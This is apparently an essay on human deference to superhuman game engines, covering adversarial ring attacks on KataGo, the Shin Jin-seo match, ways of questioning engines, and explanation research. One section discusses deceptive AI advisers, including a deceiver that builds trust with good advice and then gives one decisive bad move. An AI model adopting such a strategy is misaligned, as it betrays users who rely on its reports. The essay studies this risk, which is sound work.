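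According to Morse, the well-known attacks had stopped working by August 2026. He believes that KataGo misjudges many other patterns, and suggests that the ring became famous because people could easily understand it. He finds the search for such patterns rather pointless, since the developers can train KataGo on each new one.

These attacks matter less than their success rate suggests for a player who wants advice on an ordinary game. Such rings seldom arise unless someone aims for them, so KataGo's usual record is a fair guide to how good its advice is. The record is no longer a fair guide if an opponent knows which engine the player relies on and can steer the game towards positions the engine misjudges. The player can't rely on KataGo's evaluation for warning, because it stays favourable until shortly before the stones die.

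### Good moves that the player cannot follow up

Even a correct recommendation can be bad advice for someone who may not be able to follow it through. Suppose the engine's best move wins by force, but only if the player finds the next five moves alone, and the player has an 80% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A quieter move that gives a smaller advantage is the better choice if this player would go on to win 60% of the time. The engine would still rank it lower, because it evaluates moves as if both sides will go on playing like engines.

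An adviser needs a model of how people play to find the quieter move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes one called Maia. Maia has a network like AlphaZero's, but it was trained to predict the moves people made in online games, and it doesn't search. The researchers trained nine versions for players rated from about 1100 to 1900. Maia predicts roughly half of people's moves exactly, more than Stockfish or Leela does, and each version is most accurate for players near its own level. It can therefore predict many mistakes as well as good moves.

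Some of the same researchers used Maia to test whether the strongest engine is also the best partner. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), Hamade, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues paired a strong engine with a weak one that played like a person. In one game, a coin toss before every move decided which engine made it. In another, the strong engine named a type of piece and the weak one chose how to move it. An ordinary top engine was a poor partner in both games. The researchers then trained other engines to allow for the weak partner's likely moves. These engines were weaker at normal chess, but teams with them beat teams with the ordinary one.

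The partners in those games were programs, so the result may not carry over fully to people. The objection does not apply when an engine chooses every move, because nobody has to find the follow-up alone. It is strongest for preparation and study, because a player who memorizes an engine's move at home will not have the engine when the opponent replies unexpectedly.

### Advisers that might want the player to lose

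The argument for deference assumes that the adviser's record came from honest advice and that its advice is still honest. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy, Häggström and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment without this assumption, in which some chess advisers would help the player win and others would make the player lose by giving bad advice that looks good. The player wouldn't know which kind was advising them. The researchers hope that practice with such advisers would prepare people for more general AI systems that are much cleverer than their users and may not share their aims.

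Members of the online forum LessWrong later tried a version of this with people in every role. A weak player faced a stronger opponent and took suggestions from several experienced players, some of whom had instructions to make the weak player lose. There were too few games to show how often a weak player would choose well, but they illustrate why asking for reasons might not be enough. A strong player can make a plausible case for a bad move that the weak player can't refute.

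Following the advice can still be better than ignoring it when there is a small chance that the adviser is deceptive. If an honest adviser is right on 95 of 100 decisions and a deceptive one is always wrong, a player who follows the advice gets 95 × (1 − d) right on average, where d is the chance of deception. This falls below the 80 that the player would get right alone once d is above about 16%. But a careful deceiver would give excellent advice for thirty moves and one bad recommendation at the moment that decides the game. The player could then lose despite getting nearly every decision right, and the adviser's good record would offer little protection.

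This worry is mostly theoretical with Stockfish and KataGo, since users can run them on their own computers and compare their recommendations with those of other engines. Users have more reason to worry about an adviser that only its owner can inspect, especially if the owner gains from users' mistakes.

### Do people improve on the machine?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, a small but statistically clear difference. If experts could recognize their adviser's mistakes, an expert with an adviser would do better than either alone.

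In experiments where people were better than the AI, adding the AI tended to help, but where the AI was better, as it would be with superhuman advice, adding people tended to make the results worse. This follows from the arithmetic of overriding if people override the AI too often and in the wrong cases. However, most of the experiments did not involve world-class experts or superhuman programs. They show what usually happens when people decide for themselves when to follow the AI, and a well-trained specialist might do better.

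Correspondence chess tests whether such specialists still add much to engine analysis. Players have days for each move, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use engines. They can run several programs for hours, compare the results and investigate lines that a program dropped early. If their judgement still added much, the best players should regularly beat the others, but in recent top events the great majority of games have ended in draws.

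The draws show that human judgement rarely decides a game when both players have engines, but they don't prove that the humans contribute nothing. Chess is probably a draw with good play from both sides, so when both players have strong engines and plenty of time, even real insight may not be enough to win. A player who recognized a fortress that the engine had misjudged would save half a point, and the result would look like any other draw.

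### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo in Seoul for a cash prize and a car. The games tested how an expert who had learned from an engine for years would play against it. Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* cites a 2022 study in which 37.5% of Shin's moves matched KataGo's recommendation, compared with an average of 28.5% for professionals.

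The terms favoured Shin, who had chosen the handicap himself. He placed two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move. White normally gets about 7.5 points to compensate for moving second, but KataGo got only half a point. Morse estimates the total head start at 18 to 18.5 points. Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds.

KataGo didn't use its full handicap settings either, because the organizers turned some of them down for the match. According to Morse, its developers had prepared it for handicap games by matching copies that could search a lot against copies that could search little. The copies with more search learned aggressive moves that a weaker opponent was unlikely to answer correctly.

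Lee (2026) reports in *Ten Years after Lee Sedol, Even Shin Jin-seo Could Not Get Past the Wall of AI* that Shin resigned the first game on 17 July after 245 moves. KataGo's first approach to a corner was so unusual that Morse thought the handicap mode must be on. By Morse's account, Shin similarly took the move as a sign that KataGo would try to exploit him rather than simply choose the best moves. He therefore played too defensively, then felt he had to make up for it and started a fight in the centre. Morse says that a person who fights an engine has already lost without knowing it.

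Shin had been trying to work out the reason for an unexplained move, and he seems to have guessed wrong. This mistake hurt his position more than the odd move did. Morse still can't explain why KataGo played that move, because such a move should have been extremely rare with the handicap mode off.

The second game, on 19 July, lasted 290 moves and about four hours and 50 minutes. Shin won by 4.5 points (Cheon, 2026, *"Humanity's Representative" Shin Jin-seo Overcomes AI with Two Stones*). Early in the game, the players filled a corner with one of the longest and most complicated standard sequences in Go. Such a sequence is normally dangerous for a human, but Shin had memorized the correct replies while studying with KataGo, so he played it without a mistake and left less of the board for KataGo to complicate. Later he also survived a real fight, which Morse says no one had done before.

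Shin won the third game on 21 July by 11.5 points in 221 moves. Seoul Shinmun's *A Human Triumph over the AI God of Go* (2026) attributes the win to a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights. Morse noticed that Shin was willing to give up a little of his lead to simplify the rest of the game. KataGo scores such moves as small losses, but they were good moves for someone who was ahead and didn't want to fight an engine.

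Live in the Future quotes Shin as saying afterwards that copying AI moves had "led to heavy fighting and frequent, easy losses". This may not explain why he lost the first game. He doesn't name a game in the quotation, and he lost only once in the match, so the "frequent" losses must include games played elsewhere. The site does say that he lost the first game by playing the way KataGo had taught him, but it also says that he "reverted to instinct" in that game, which hardly fits with copying.

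Edaily's *"I Played My Own Go Rather Than Imitate AI"* (2026) reports that Shin returned to his own style after the first defeat. Morse's account is more specific about the cause of that defeat, saying that Shin misread a strange opening move. Imitating AI may have contributed to the loss, but that explanation is not well supported. In the games he won, Shin still used what he had learned from the engine, since his memorized corner sequence came from KataGo.

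The scores are weak evidence of how much stronger KataGo is than Shin. Shin had a head start of about 18 points. He won the second game by 4.5, so he lost about 13.5 points of his lead, and he won the third by 11.5, so he lost only about 6.5. Live in the Future concludes that the gap depends on how the human plays, which is plausible, but three games are far too few to establish it, as the site concedes. Shin also gave up some of the points deliberately to get simpler positions, so those points don't measure mistakes. Morse doesn't believe what the third result suggests, that Shin could nearly match KataGo with no head start beyond the first move.

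A better comparison is with casual games in which professionals take the same handicap against FineArt, another superhuman Go engine. Morse puts their win rate at about 10%, or a little more for the very best. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two games out of three only about 3% of the time, so Shin probably had better chances than professionals usually have in those games. But the casual games allow only a minute per move, and Shin's extra time and KataGo's reduced settings could explain much of the difference. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* also calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already beaten it with the ring trick, though Shin won without a trick of that kind.

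On deference, the match is most useful as an example of a human choosing moves that an engine ranks lower. Shin could accept KataGo's evaluation that another move was worth more points and still avoid that move, because he would have to play the rest of the game himself. His success supports the objection about follow-up moves, but it gives no reason to override an engine about which move is best in itself.

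Morse thinks a top player may be able to challenge the engine in one area, reading out sequences of moves. In his view, Shin did this better than KataGo in all three games but was much worse at judging which of the resulting positions was better. If Morse is right, a player like Shin should trust his own judgement most when he can follow a sequence to a definite result, such as the capture of a group. The player should defer to the engine when choosing between two quiet positions that each look slightly favourable.

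In an interview with Kim (2026), *Shin Jin-seo: "Not That I Beat AI, but That the Gap Can Narrow"*, Shin said he didn't think he had beaten AI and that games without a handicap were still too hard. He thinks players should try to understand AI rather than imitate it. The sponsors plan another match next year. According to Morse, they may keep the two stones but turn on KataGo's handicap mode and let it keep searching during its opponent's turns.

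## Questioning the engine to find out why a move is good

An engine gives no reasons for its moves, but it will evaluate any position, including ones that never arose in the game, and players use this to work out the reasons themselves. To find out why they shouldn't capture a pawn, for example, they set up the position after the capture and look at the engine's reply. The engine still gives only a move, a numerical evaluation and a line of play. The player chooses which positions to test and interprets the results, so a badly chosen test can leave them confident in a false reason.

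In *Advancing Human Understanding with Deep Learning Go AI Engines* (2022), the mathematician Attila Egri-Nagy and the professional Go player Antti Törmänen compare a Go engine to a teacher who doesn't speak and can only point. They advise players to form a hypothesis before looking at the engine's output. After a loss, for instance, a player might decide that the plan was sound but one exchange was mistimed, and then check that against the engine. A player who looks at the engine's move first has no prediction to test, and almost any move looks natural once it is on the screen.

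### Playing the move the engine rejected

Players often want to know what was wrong with their own idea. They make the rejected move on an analysis board, and the engine shows the best reply. If that reply wins a knight, they can see that their move was bad because it loses a knight.

The same method works when the opponent seems to have a good answer to the engine's move. A strong amateur Go player describes this in a comment on an essay by Henrik Karlsson. The engine recommends a move, and the player sees an obvious reply that isn't in the engine's main line. So the player puts the reply on the board, runs the engine again, and discovers that the reply fails because of one stone nearby. From then on, the player knows to look for a stone like that.

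One of the grandmasters who worked with Schut and colleagues rejected a good move because they could not make such a check. AlphaZero's move advanced a pawn on the edge of the board. The grandmaster decided against it because Black could move a rook to c5 and try to keep an extra pawn or piece. Black does this in AlphaZero's line, and White pushes the pawn two squares further, because the rook is badly placed on c5 and the pawn weakens Black's position. The grandmasters saw AlphaZero's lines only after solving the training positions, and they could not try out moves against it. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players do so in future work.

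A refutation can mislead because the engine shows the reply with the best score rather than the one easiest to understand. If a bad move loses to a simple capture but loses slightly faster to a twelve-move manoeuvre, the engine shows the manoeuvre. Often there is no refutation, only a quiet reply and a slightly lower evaluation. The player can then ask about the quiet reply, but the questioning has to end in a position they can judge for themselves. According to *The Game Is not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020), the main line is most useful to someone who could have thought of the idea but missed a key move later in the sequence.

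### Comparing the first choice with the second

Engines can list several candidate moves with an evaluation for each. The gap between the evaluations shows how much there is to explain. If the top move wins and every other move draws, it must do something the others don't. If the top move has a 54% winning chance and the next three have 53%, there may be nothing to explain, and a player who finds a reason for the top move may be inventing it.

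Small gaps are also unstable. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen found that restarting the search in the same position can produce a different recommendation, and that the search sometimes finds a better move after millions of visits. A player can therefore run the analysis several times before trying to explain the result.

The search also examines some candidate moves much more than others, so the scores of those moves are better tested. To compare the candidates fairly, the player can play each one on the board and give the engine the same time to analyse each resulting position.

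Comparing two moves is most informative when they are similar, such as moving the same bishop to one of two squares. Moves on opposite sides of the board differ in so many ways that a player can't tell from the scores alone which difference matters. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe a related problem for strong players, whose moves are often good but slightly worse than the engine's. If the engine's advantage comes from many small effects across the whole board, they may be unable to learn anything from the comparison.

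### Letting one side pass

Some good moves seem to do nothing because their purpose is to stop the opponent from doing something. To find out what a move prevents, the player can skip the turn in the engine and see what it would play for the opponent. In another position from Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero, playing Black, puts a bishop on c6. This discourages White from advancing a pawn to f4, because the advance would now leave White with weak pawns. If Black passed instead, the engine might play the pawn advance for White.

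Passing is legal in Go, and Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2022), in *The cost of passing*, use it to measure how urgent a move is. They define the cost of passing as

c = m(position) − m(position after a pass)

where m is the engine's forecast of the points lead, seen from the side of the player whose turn it is. Suppose Black is 3 points ahead and would be 9 behind after passing. The cost is 3 − (−9) = 12 points.

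That is about the normal loss from passing on an empty board. The loss usually falls to between 12 and 7 points in the middle of the game and below 7 near the end, and reaches zero when nothing is left to gain. A loss well above the usual level means something is urgent. If it is high for both players, they are probably in a fight. If it is high for only one, the opponent has made a threat, and the opponent's best move after the pass usually shows where the threat is.

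The passing method can make ordinary moves look like responses to threats, because a pass lets the opponent move twice in a row, which hurts the player in most positions even if there is no particular threat. The size of the loss shows how much it matters to make a move at all, but not why one move is better than another.

Chess players have to be more careful with this test because their rules don't allow passing. A player in check can't meaningfully skip a turn. In zugzwang, passing would improve the position, so the test would show no danger even when the player is about to lose.

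### Changing one thing on the board

A more direct way to test a reason is to change the feature that supposedly matters and see whether the engine's evaluation changes. Schut and colleagues give an example from AlphaZero's analysis that is close to a controlled experiment.

On move nine, White has a bishop to bring into play. The grandmaster in the study moved it to e3, a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero instead moves it to g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3, so White seems to have wasted a move.

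But Black has also spent a move. It is Black's turn both after bishop to e3 at once and after bishop to g5, pawn to h6 and bishop to e3. The only difference is that in the second case Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7, and that pawn will help shelter Black's king.

In both versions, Black can now move the king to safety behind its pawns. The players exchange knights in the centre, and White's queen captures a pawn there. Black moves a knight to g4, uncovering a bishop's attack on the queen. White ignores the attack and takes the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop takes that bishop.

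By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. White has given up nine points for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, which are worth seven. The result depends on Black's pawn:

| Black's pawn | Result after the queen sacrifice |
|---|---|
| On h6 | White is better |
| On h7 | White is lost |

Since everything else is the same, the pawn must make the difference. Schut and colleagues explain that Black's king is vulnerable with the pawn on h6. The grandmaster's comments suggest one way White could exploit this. A pawn on h6 is a "hook", which White can attack by advancing a pawn to g5, opening lines towards the king. After the sacrifice, White already has a pawn on g4, one step from g5.

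This comparison explains why the sacrifice works, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero chose bishop to g5 because of the sacrifice. In AlphaZero's main line, Black exchanges the knights before attacking the bishop, and White never sacrifices the queen. The comparison also doesn't show that the grandmaster's move was losing. If the bishop goes straight to e3, White can later capture in the centre with the bishop instead of the queen, and AlphaZero's analysis continues to an ending with equal material.

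After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster also gave a different reason for bishop to g5. Moving the bishop to e3 at once lets Black exchange knights, move the other knight to the edge and then advance a pawn to f5. With a pawn on h6, that advance is "not great". Both explanations depend on the same pawn, and both may be right. A player could test the grandmaster's explanation by comparing the engine's evaluations of the position before the advance to f5, with the pawn on h6 and with it on h7.

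Most such comparisons change more than one thing. Removing a knight to see whether it matters also removes three points of material, and adding a stone in Go gives one side an extra move. The edited position may also be unlike anything in the engine's training games, which may make the evaluation less reliable. The best tests are small changes that could have happened in the game, such as a pawn one square further forward.

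### Playing the position out

A player can also take the side the engine rates as better and try to win against the engine. Walter Browne and Peter Leko learned to win with queen against rook this way. Playing the position out tests whether the player can use the advantage, and the engine may defend with replies they hadn't considered.

Losing, however, doesn't show that the original idea was wrong, because the decisive mistake may have come twenty moves later. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen call playing a superhuman Go engine hopeless and frustrating, because a person can hardly ever win. Players can start with extra stones or use a weaker version of the engine. But weakened engines sometimes make strange moves, so beating one may teach a player to exploit mistakes that people don't make.

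A useful variation is to swap sides and let the engine play the recommended move while the player looks for a refutation. This gives the player an example of how to handle the position, but it is only one game, and the engine may win because it is generally stronger rather than because of the recommended move.

### Naming a pattern

The other methods examine one position at a time. To get advice they can use in other positions, players collect many similar recommendations and look for what they have in common. The English grandmaster Matthew Sadler and his co-author Natasha Regan did this with AlphaZero's games in *Game Changer* (2019).

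One of their patterns is the advance of the rook's pawn, which starts in front of a rook at the edge of the board. Beginners usually learn not to push these pawns early, because it does little for the centre and can expose their own king. AlphaZero often pushed one far up the board towards the enemy king. A pawn on h6 takes away squares that king might need and remains a danger for the rest of the game. The advice "consider advancing the rook's pawn" is short enough to remember, and a player can try it without an engine.

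A player can't tell from the name alone when the advance is good. A collection of games in which AlphaZero pushed the pawn and won would make the idea look better than it is. The player also needs similar positions in which AlphaZero didn't push it, and has to work out what was different about them.

Schut and colleagues also object that people who look through AlphaZero's games tend to find patterns that fit ideas they already have, and may miss those they have no words for. They instead used computation to search for ideas inside AlphaZero's network.

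Starting with AlphaGo's move 37, engines showed Go players that some rules passed from masters to pupils were not always valid. According to Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, players became more willing to experiment, but they also increasingly copied engine moves without understanding them, which may be a new kind of dogma. Some memorize long sequences and learn which whole-board positions they suit. This can improve their results, but an unexpected reply may leave them unsure how to continue.

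### What happened when professionals could ask questions

Go provides a rough test of whether questioning an engine helps, because professionals could watch a superhuman program for about a year and a half before they could use one. After AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, DeepMind published more of its games, including 50 that it played against itself, but never released the program, so players could only study its moves and argue about the reasons for them.

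On 25 October 2017, Leela Zero, a free engine with the same general design, became available. Tools such as Lizzie soon displayed its output on a board. Players could enter their own games and see the candidate moves, the winning chance for each, the expected continuation and how much they lost by choosing a different move. They could also try any reply and see how the engine would respond.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. They used Leela Zero to grade each one:

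gap = winning chance after the engine's move − winning chance after the player's move

If the engine's move gives a 56% chance of winning and the player's gives 53%, the gap is 3 percentage points. The average gap was 3.49 points and the median 1.68, so some large mistakes pulled up the average. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, later studied more than 5.8 million moves going back to 1950.

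In the 2020 study, the gap hardly changed between AlphaGo's match and the release of Leela Zero. After that release, it fell clearly, but almost entirely in the first 50 moves of the game, with no visible improvement between moves 51 and 140. The fall remained when Shin, Kim and Kim allowed for differences between players.

They also used South Korea's compulsory military service to find players who had little access to engines. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months before the age of 29. Players in the army could enter at most about one tournament a month and lacked the time and the powerful computers to study with an engine. If engines caused the improvement, players outside the army should have improved more.

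Shin, Kim and Kim estimated this difference with the equation

gap = player effect + month effect + β × (has access) × (after the event) + error

The player effect accounts for differences in skill between players, and the month effect accounts for changes that affect everyone. β measures how much more the gap changed for players with access than for those in the army. A negative β means players with access improved more.

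| Period compared with the time before AlphaGo | β, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | −0.076 | 0.133 |
| October 2017 to March 2020 | −0.278 | 0.094 |

Only the second estimate is statistically clear. To check whether army service itself made players worse, Shin, Kim and Kim compared players who served in 2015 with those who didn't, using only games played before AlphaGo's match. The difference was 0.081 points with a standard error of 0.090, so they found no clear effect.

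The army comparison is good evidence that access to engines helped, but weaker evidence that seeing AlphaGo's moves did not. The 95% range for the AlphaGo estimate runs from about −0.34 to +0.18, which includes the effect found after Leela Zero's release. The timing of the fall among players generally is better evidence of a difference between the two periods, but by late 2017 those players had also had a year and a half to absorb AlphaGo's ideas.

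### Did reasons help, or only access?

Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn more from an AI when they can see its "reasoning process". Their results don't establish this, because Leela Zero changed several things at once. Players could get evaluations as well as moves, ask about their own games, test alternatives and do all this as often as they liked. The tools also stated no reasons, though players could work them out from the output.

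In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2023), Choi, Kang and colleagues found a similar improvement but described its cause differently. They studied 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in games from 2015 to 2019. Before an engine became publicly available, the players' moves were on average 2.47 percentage points worse than the engine's best choice. Afterwards the gap fell by about 0.76 points. Choi and colleagues say that AI shows people whether their own choice was good or poor but does not explain why a choice is better. On this view, players could improve through repeated correction, much as a person learns to throw darts by seeing where the darts land.

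Karlsson suggests that reasons may even have held players back. He got the impression from online forums that Lizzie's users mostly looked for moves where their winning chance suddenly dropped. Open engines may have helped by letting people see huge numbers of good moves and absorb the patterns directly, without the simplified rules people use to explain the game.

The amateur who replied to him doubts that casual players on a forum are a good guide to what professionals do. He says strong players often explore variations in depth and relate them to positions they know. He adds that the two explanations are compatible, since trying out replies and seeing them fail is a way to train pattern recognition. His account is plausible, but it is based on his own experience and watching a professional's broadcasts.

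Older chess computers provide some evidence that access to a computer can help players even when its advice isn't superhuman. Choi and colleagues describe a study by Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka, who used the fact that Western European players could get chess computers from 1977 and Soviet players only from 1989. The computers were weaker than the best humans, but they helped less skilled players who had few opportunities to train, because those players could now have an opponent whenever they wanted one.

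Professionals improved in the opening but not in the middle game. Standard corner sequences recur in the opening, so the improvement there is consistent with either better understanding or memorization. Middle-game positions vary much more, and Shin, Kim and Kim suggest that this may be why players didn't improve there. If questioning engines had given professionals a much better general understanding of Go, they should have played better in unfamiliar middle-game positions too.

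Professional play was also changing before anyone could question a superhuman engine. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the fate of each group of stones depended on what happened elsewhere on the board. Professional games became more interconnected after 2008, and especially in 2016–2019. This is a measure of style rather than quality, and the 2016–2019 period includes time both before and after Leela Zero's release. Still, the finding makes it harder to attribute every change in play to the release of one tool.

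An experiment could separate the explanations by giving three groups of players the same positions and study time. One group would see only the engine's moves, another would also see its evaluations, and a third could try any reply. All three would then play new and altered positions without the engine. If the third group did best, questioning the engine would have helped beyond seeing more of its answers.

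## Rules and verbal explanations added afterwards

Players can work out an engine's reasons themselves by questioning it, or they can get an explanation from another source. A coach can explain the move, an algorithm can condense thousands of the engine's decisions into one rule, or a language model can write a paragraph about the move. These added explanations are produced after the engine has found its answer, so they may not match how it got there.

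### Faithful or useful

An explanation is faithful if it gives the considerations that actually produced the answer, and useful if it helps people get later cases right. An explanation can have either property without the other.

John Nunn's "third-rank defence" is useful but not faithful, because the program that built the endgame database used no such idea. A full record of the arithmetic behind one of KataGo's moves would be completely faithful, but reading billions of multiplications wouldn't help anyone play better. Some explanations are both useful and faithful, such as "the capture loses the queen" when an engine rejects a capture because its search found a reply that wins the queen. That explanation is true of the search and helps the player next time.

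An explanation can help a student who only wants to improve even if it doesn't give the program's actual reasons, but someone deciding whether to trust the program needs those reasons. Suppose a program classifies a mole as dangerous because there is a ruler in the photograph, but the explanation mentions the mole's ragged edge. The doctor may learn something true about moles without ever finding out that the program is unreliable.

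Researchers can test an explanation's usefulness by giving it to people and then having them solve new cases. To test its faithfulness, they can change a factor the explanation mentions and see whether the program's answer changes.

### What a short rule leaves out

Short rules are easy to remember but miss many cases. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, collected 200,000 chess positions, half of them clearly better for the player to move and half clearly worse, according to Stockfish. The player to move was ahead in material in 61.5% of the good positions and 5.5% of the bad ones. Someone who called a position good if the player to move was ahead in material, and bad otherwise, would therefore be right about 78% of the time. Adding conditions, for instance about advanced pawns or king safety, can make the rule more accurate but also harder to apply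 in a timed game.

In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021) looked for the single line of advice that would help people most. They tested this in an online game about managing a kitchen. A chef, a sous-chef and a server make four burgers, which each need chopping, cooking and plating in that order. The workers are good at different jobs. If the server is free but the only available task is cooking, the player can either assign it to the server, who will take a long time, or leave the server idle until there is a burger to plate.

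The algorithm first learns an optimal strategy by trial and error. It then goes through records of people's games and scores every possible tip of the form "if this is the situation, do that":

gain = Σ [Q(s, action with the tip) − Q(s, action the person took)]

Q(s, a) is the best total score still available after taking action a in situation s, and the sum runs over all recorded decisions. Tips score higher under this formula when they correct mistakes that lose many steps. Suppose that in 100 games people make one mistake in 40 games, losing a tenth of a step each time, and another in 10 games, losing three steps each time. Correcting the common mistake saves 4 steps in all, while correcting the rare one saves 30. The calculation assumes that a tip won't much change which situations people get into.

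Bastani and colleagues recorded 355 people playing without tips and used those records to produce the tips. They then randomly assigned 2,328 new players to four groups. The first group got no tip, the second got the algorithm's tip, the third got the tip experienced players had recommended most often, and the fourth got a tip from a simpler algorithm that copied frequent actions from the optimal strategy. Some people played three rounds with a full staff. The others played two rounds, lost the chef, and then played four more.

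| Kitchen | Fewest possible steps | Average in the last round with the algorithm's tip | Played optimally with that tip | Played optimally in the other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full staff | 20 | 22.5 | 35% | 24–29% |
| Without the chef | 34 | 37.1 | 19% | under 1% |

The algorithm's tip for the kitchen without a chef was "Server should cook twice". It looks like bad advice because the server cooks slowly. People followed it less often than the experienced players' tip, "Server should cook once", which was more intuitive but wrong. The simpler algorithm's tip was that the sous-chef should plate twice, and people who got it did worse than people who got no tip.

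None of these tips includes a reason, so they are non-explanatory advice in a more general form. Players still had to work out how to run the rest of the kitchen, and Bastani and colleagues report that they did, finding improvements the tip didn't mention. But players could see the tip in every round and the kitchen stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have done without the tip or in a different kitchen.

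### Teaching people where to look

The psychologist Falk Lieder and his colleagues try to discover good ways of planning and teach them to people. In their experiments, people choose a route through a network in which every location contains a gain or a loss. Before setting out, they can pay a fee for each location whose gain or loss they want to see. A computer works out which locations are worth looking at and when to stop looking.

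In one version, the amounts are small near the start and large at the end. The best strategy is to look at the final destinations first and start moving as soon as one of them shows the highest possible gain. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence to Improve People's Planning Strategies*, built a tutoring program that gave people feedback on how they planned. People improved more with it than with conventional training, and the benefit lasted and also carried over to a harder task. This is better evidence of understanding than the kitchen game provides, because people had to use the strategy in a task they hadn't practised.

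Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder (2021), in *Automatic Discovery of Interpretable Planning Strategies*, turned a computer's planning strategies into flowcharts. Their algorithm searches for a short logical rule that fits examples of the computer's planning. If no short rule fits them all, it sets some examples aside until it finds a rule that fits the rest and still performs well. This sacrifices some faithfulness to the computer's planning for a rule that people can follow. People who received the flowcharts planned better in three kinds of task. However, these tasks are small and artificial, and each has a good short strategy, which a difficult chess position may not have.

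### Rules that teach and rules that harm

Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires a program to teach people something that they wouldn't learn from the same examples without it. Muggleton and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* with Metagol, a program that learns logical rules. The concept was a relation similar in kind to "grandparent". People who had only the examples didn't learn it, but people who received Metagol's rule could apply it correctly. The experiment showed that people can easily use some rules that they would struggle to discover from examples.

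Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, then asked whether a correct rule could also make people worse. They measured

effect = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying examples alone

so a negative number means that the explanation did harm.

Most people already play noughts and crosses well, so the researchers disguised it. In their Island Game, a player wins by controlling all three territories of an island or three territories with the same resource. These winning sets correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses. Participants answered 15 questions, studied 9 training positions with the correct answers, and then answered 15 more questions, which were rotated and reflected versions of the first 15. During training, one group also saw explanations generated from a program's rules.

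The rule for winning in two moves relies on the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. Under this rule, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent then can't win at once and can block only one of the pairs. Without the idea of a pair, the player would have to check every reply.

Ai and colleagues found that explanations helped if they fell within a "cognitive window" and otherwise could leave people significantly worse than those who studied alone. To fall within the window, the rules have to be short enough to learn, and applying them has to take less mental work than solving the problem directly. The researchers estimate how hard a set of rules is to learn from the number of possible sets that a learner would have to search:

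mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of rules, m is the number of rule templates, p is the number of available concepts and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. With four templates, five concepts and two conditions, there are 4 × 5³ = 500 possible rules, which gives 250,000 sets of two rules and 125 million sets of three. People probably don't search through rules in this way, but the formula shows how quickly a few extra rules can become too much.

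A correct rule can do harm if people remember only part of it and apply that part instead of their own judgement. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), people learn only some of the rules of a simple game when the description is long. The paper also suggests that the order of lessons matters, because learning one concept can make the next rule easier to learn.

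### Backgammon and poker

Backgammon players have condensed computer advice into rules since the early 1990s, when Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a program that, like AlphaZero later, learned mainly by playing against itself. With certain opening rolls, experts used to leave a single piece on an important point and hope to cover it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead chose to separate the two pieces furthest from home. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how experts played out such positions many times and came to agree. "Separate the back pieces" is an easy rule to remember, but it doesn't work equally well for every roll. Later programs rated the move clearly better than the old one after a roll of 4 and 1, but about equal after 2 and 1.

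Other backgammon rules are arithmetic. Players can offer to double the stakes, and an opponent who refuses loses the game at the current stake. Tom Keith's *Cube Handling in Noncontact Positions* (2004) gives a formula for races, in which the two sides' pieces have passed each other. Both players count how far their pieces have to travel, with some corrections for badly placed ones, and the leader then increases their own count by a seventh. The leader should make a first offer to double if the result is at most 4 above the opponent's count, and the opponent should accept if it is at least 2 above. If the leader's count is 70, it becomes 80. An opponent on 78 should accept, but an opponent on 79 should refuse. The formula is sometimes wrong and doesn't show why the fraction is a seventh, but people can use it during a game.

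Poker is harder to condense into rules because good play is partly random. A solver is a program that calculates a strategy for each player such that neither could gain by changing only their own. It may advise betting with a certain hand 37% of the time and checking (passing without betting) the other 63%.

A simple case shows where such percentages come from. The pot contains P, and a player bets B with either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one. The opponent beats only the worthless hands. If too few of the bets are bluffs, the opponent can always fold, and if too many are, the opponent can always call. The opponent gains nothing from either policy when the share of bluffs, b, satisfies

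b(P + B) − (1 − b)B = 0, which gives b = B / (P + 2B)

By a similar calculation, the opponent should call P / (P + B) of the time. If the pot and the bet are both 100, a third of the bets should be bluffs and the opponent should call half of them. With a bet of 10,000 into the same pot, almost half should be bluffs and the opponent should call about 1% of the time.

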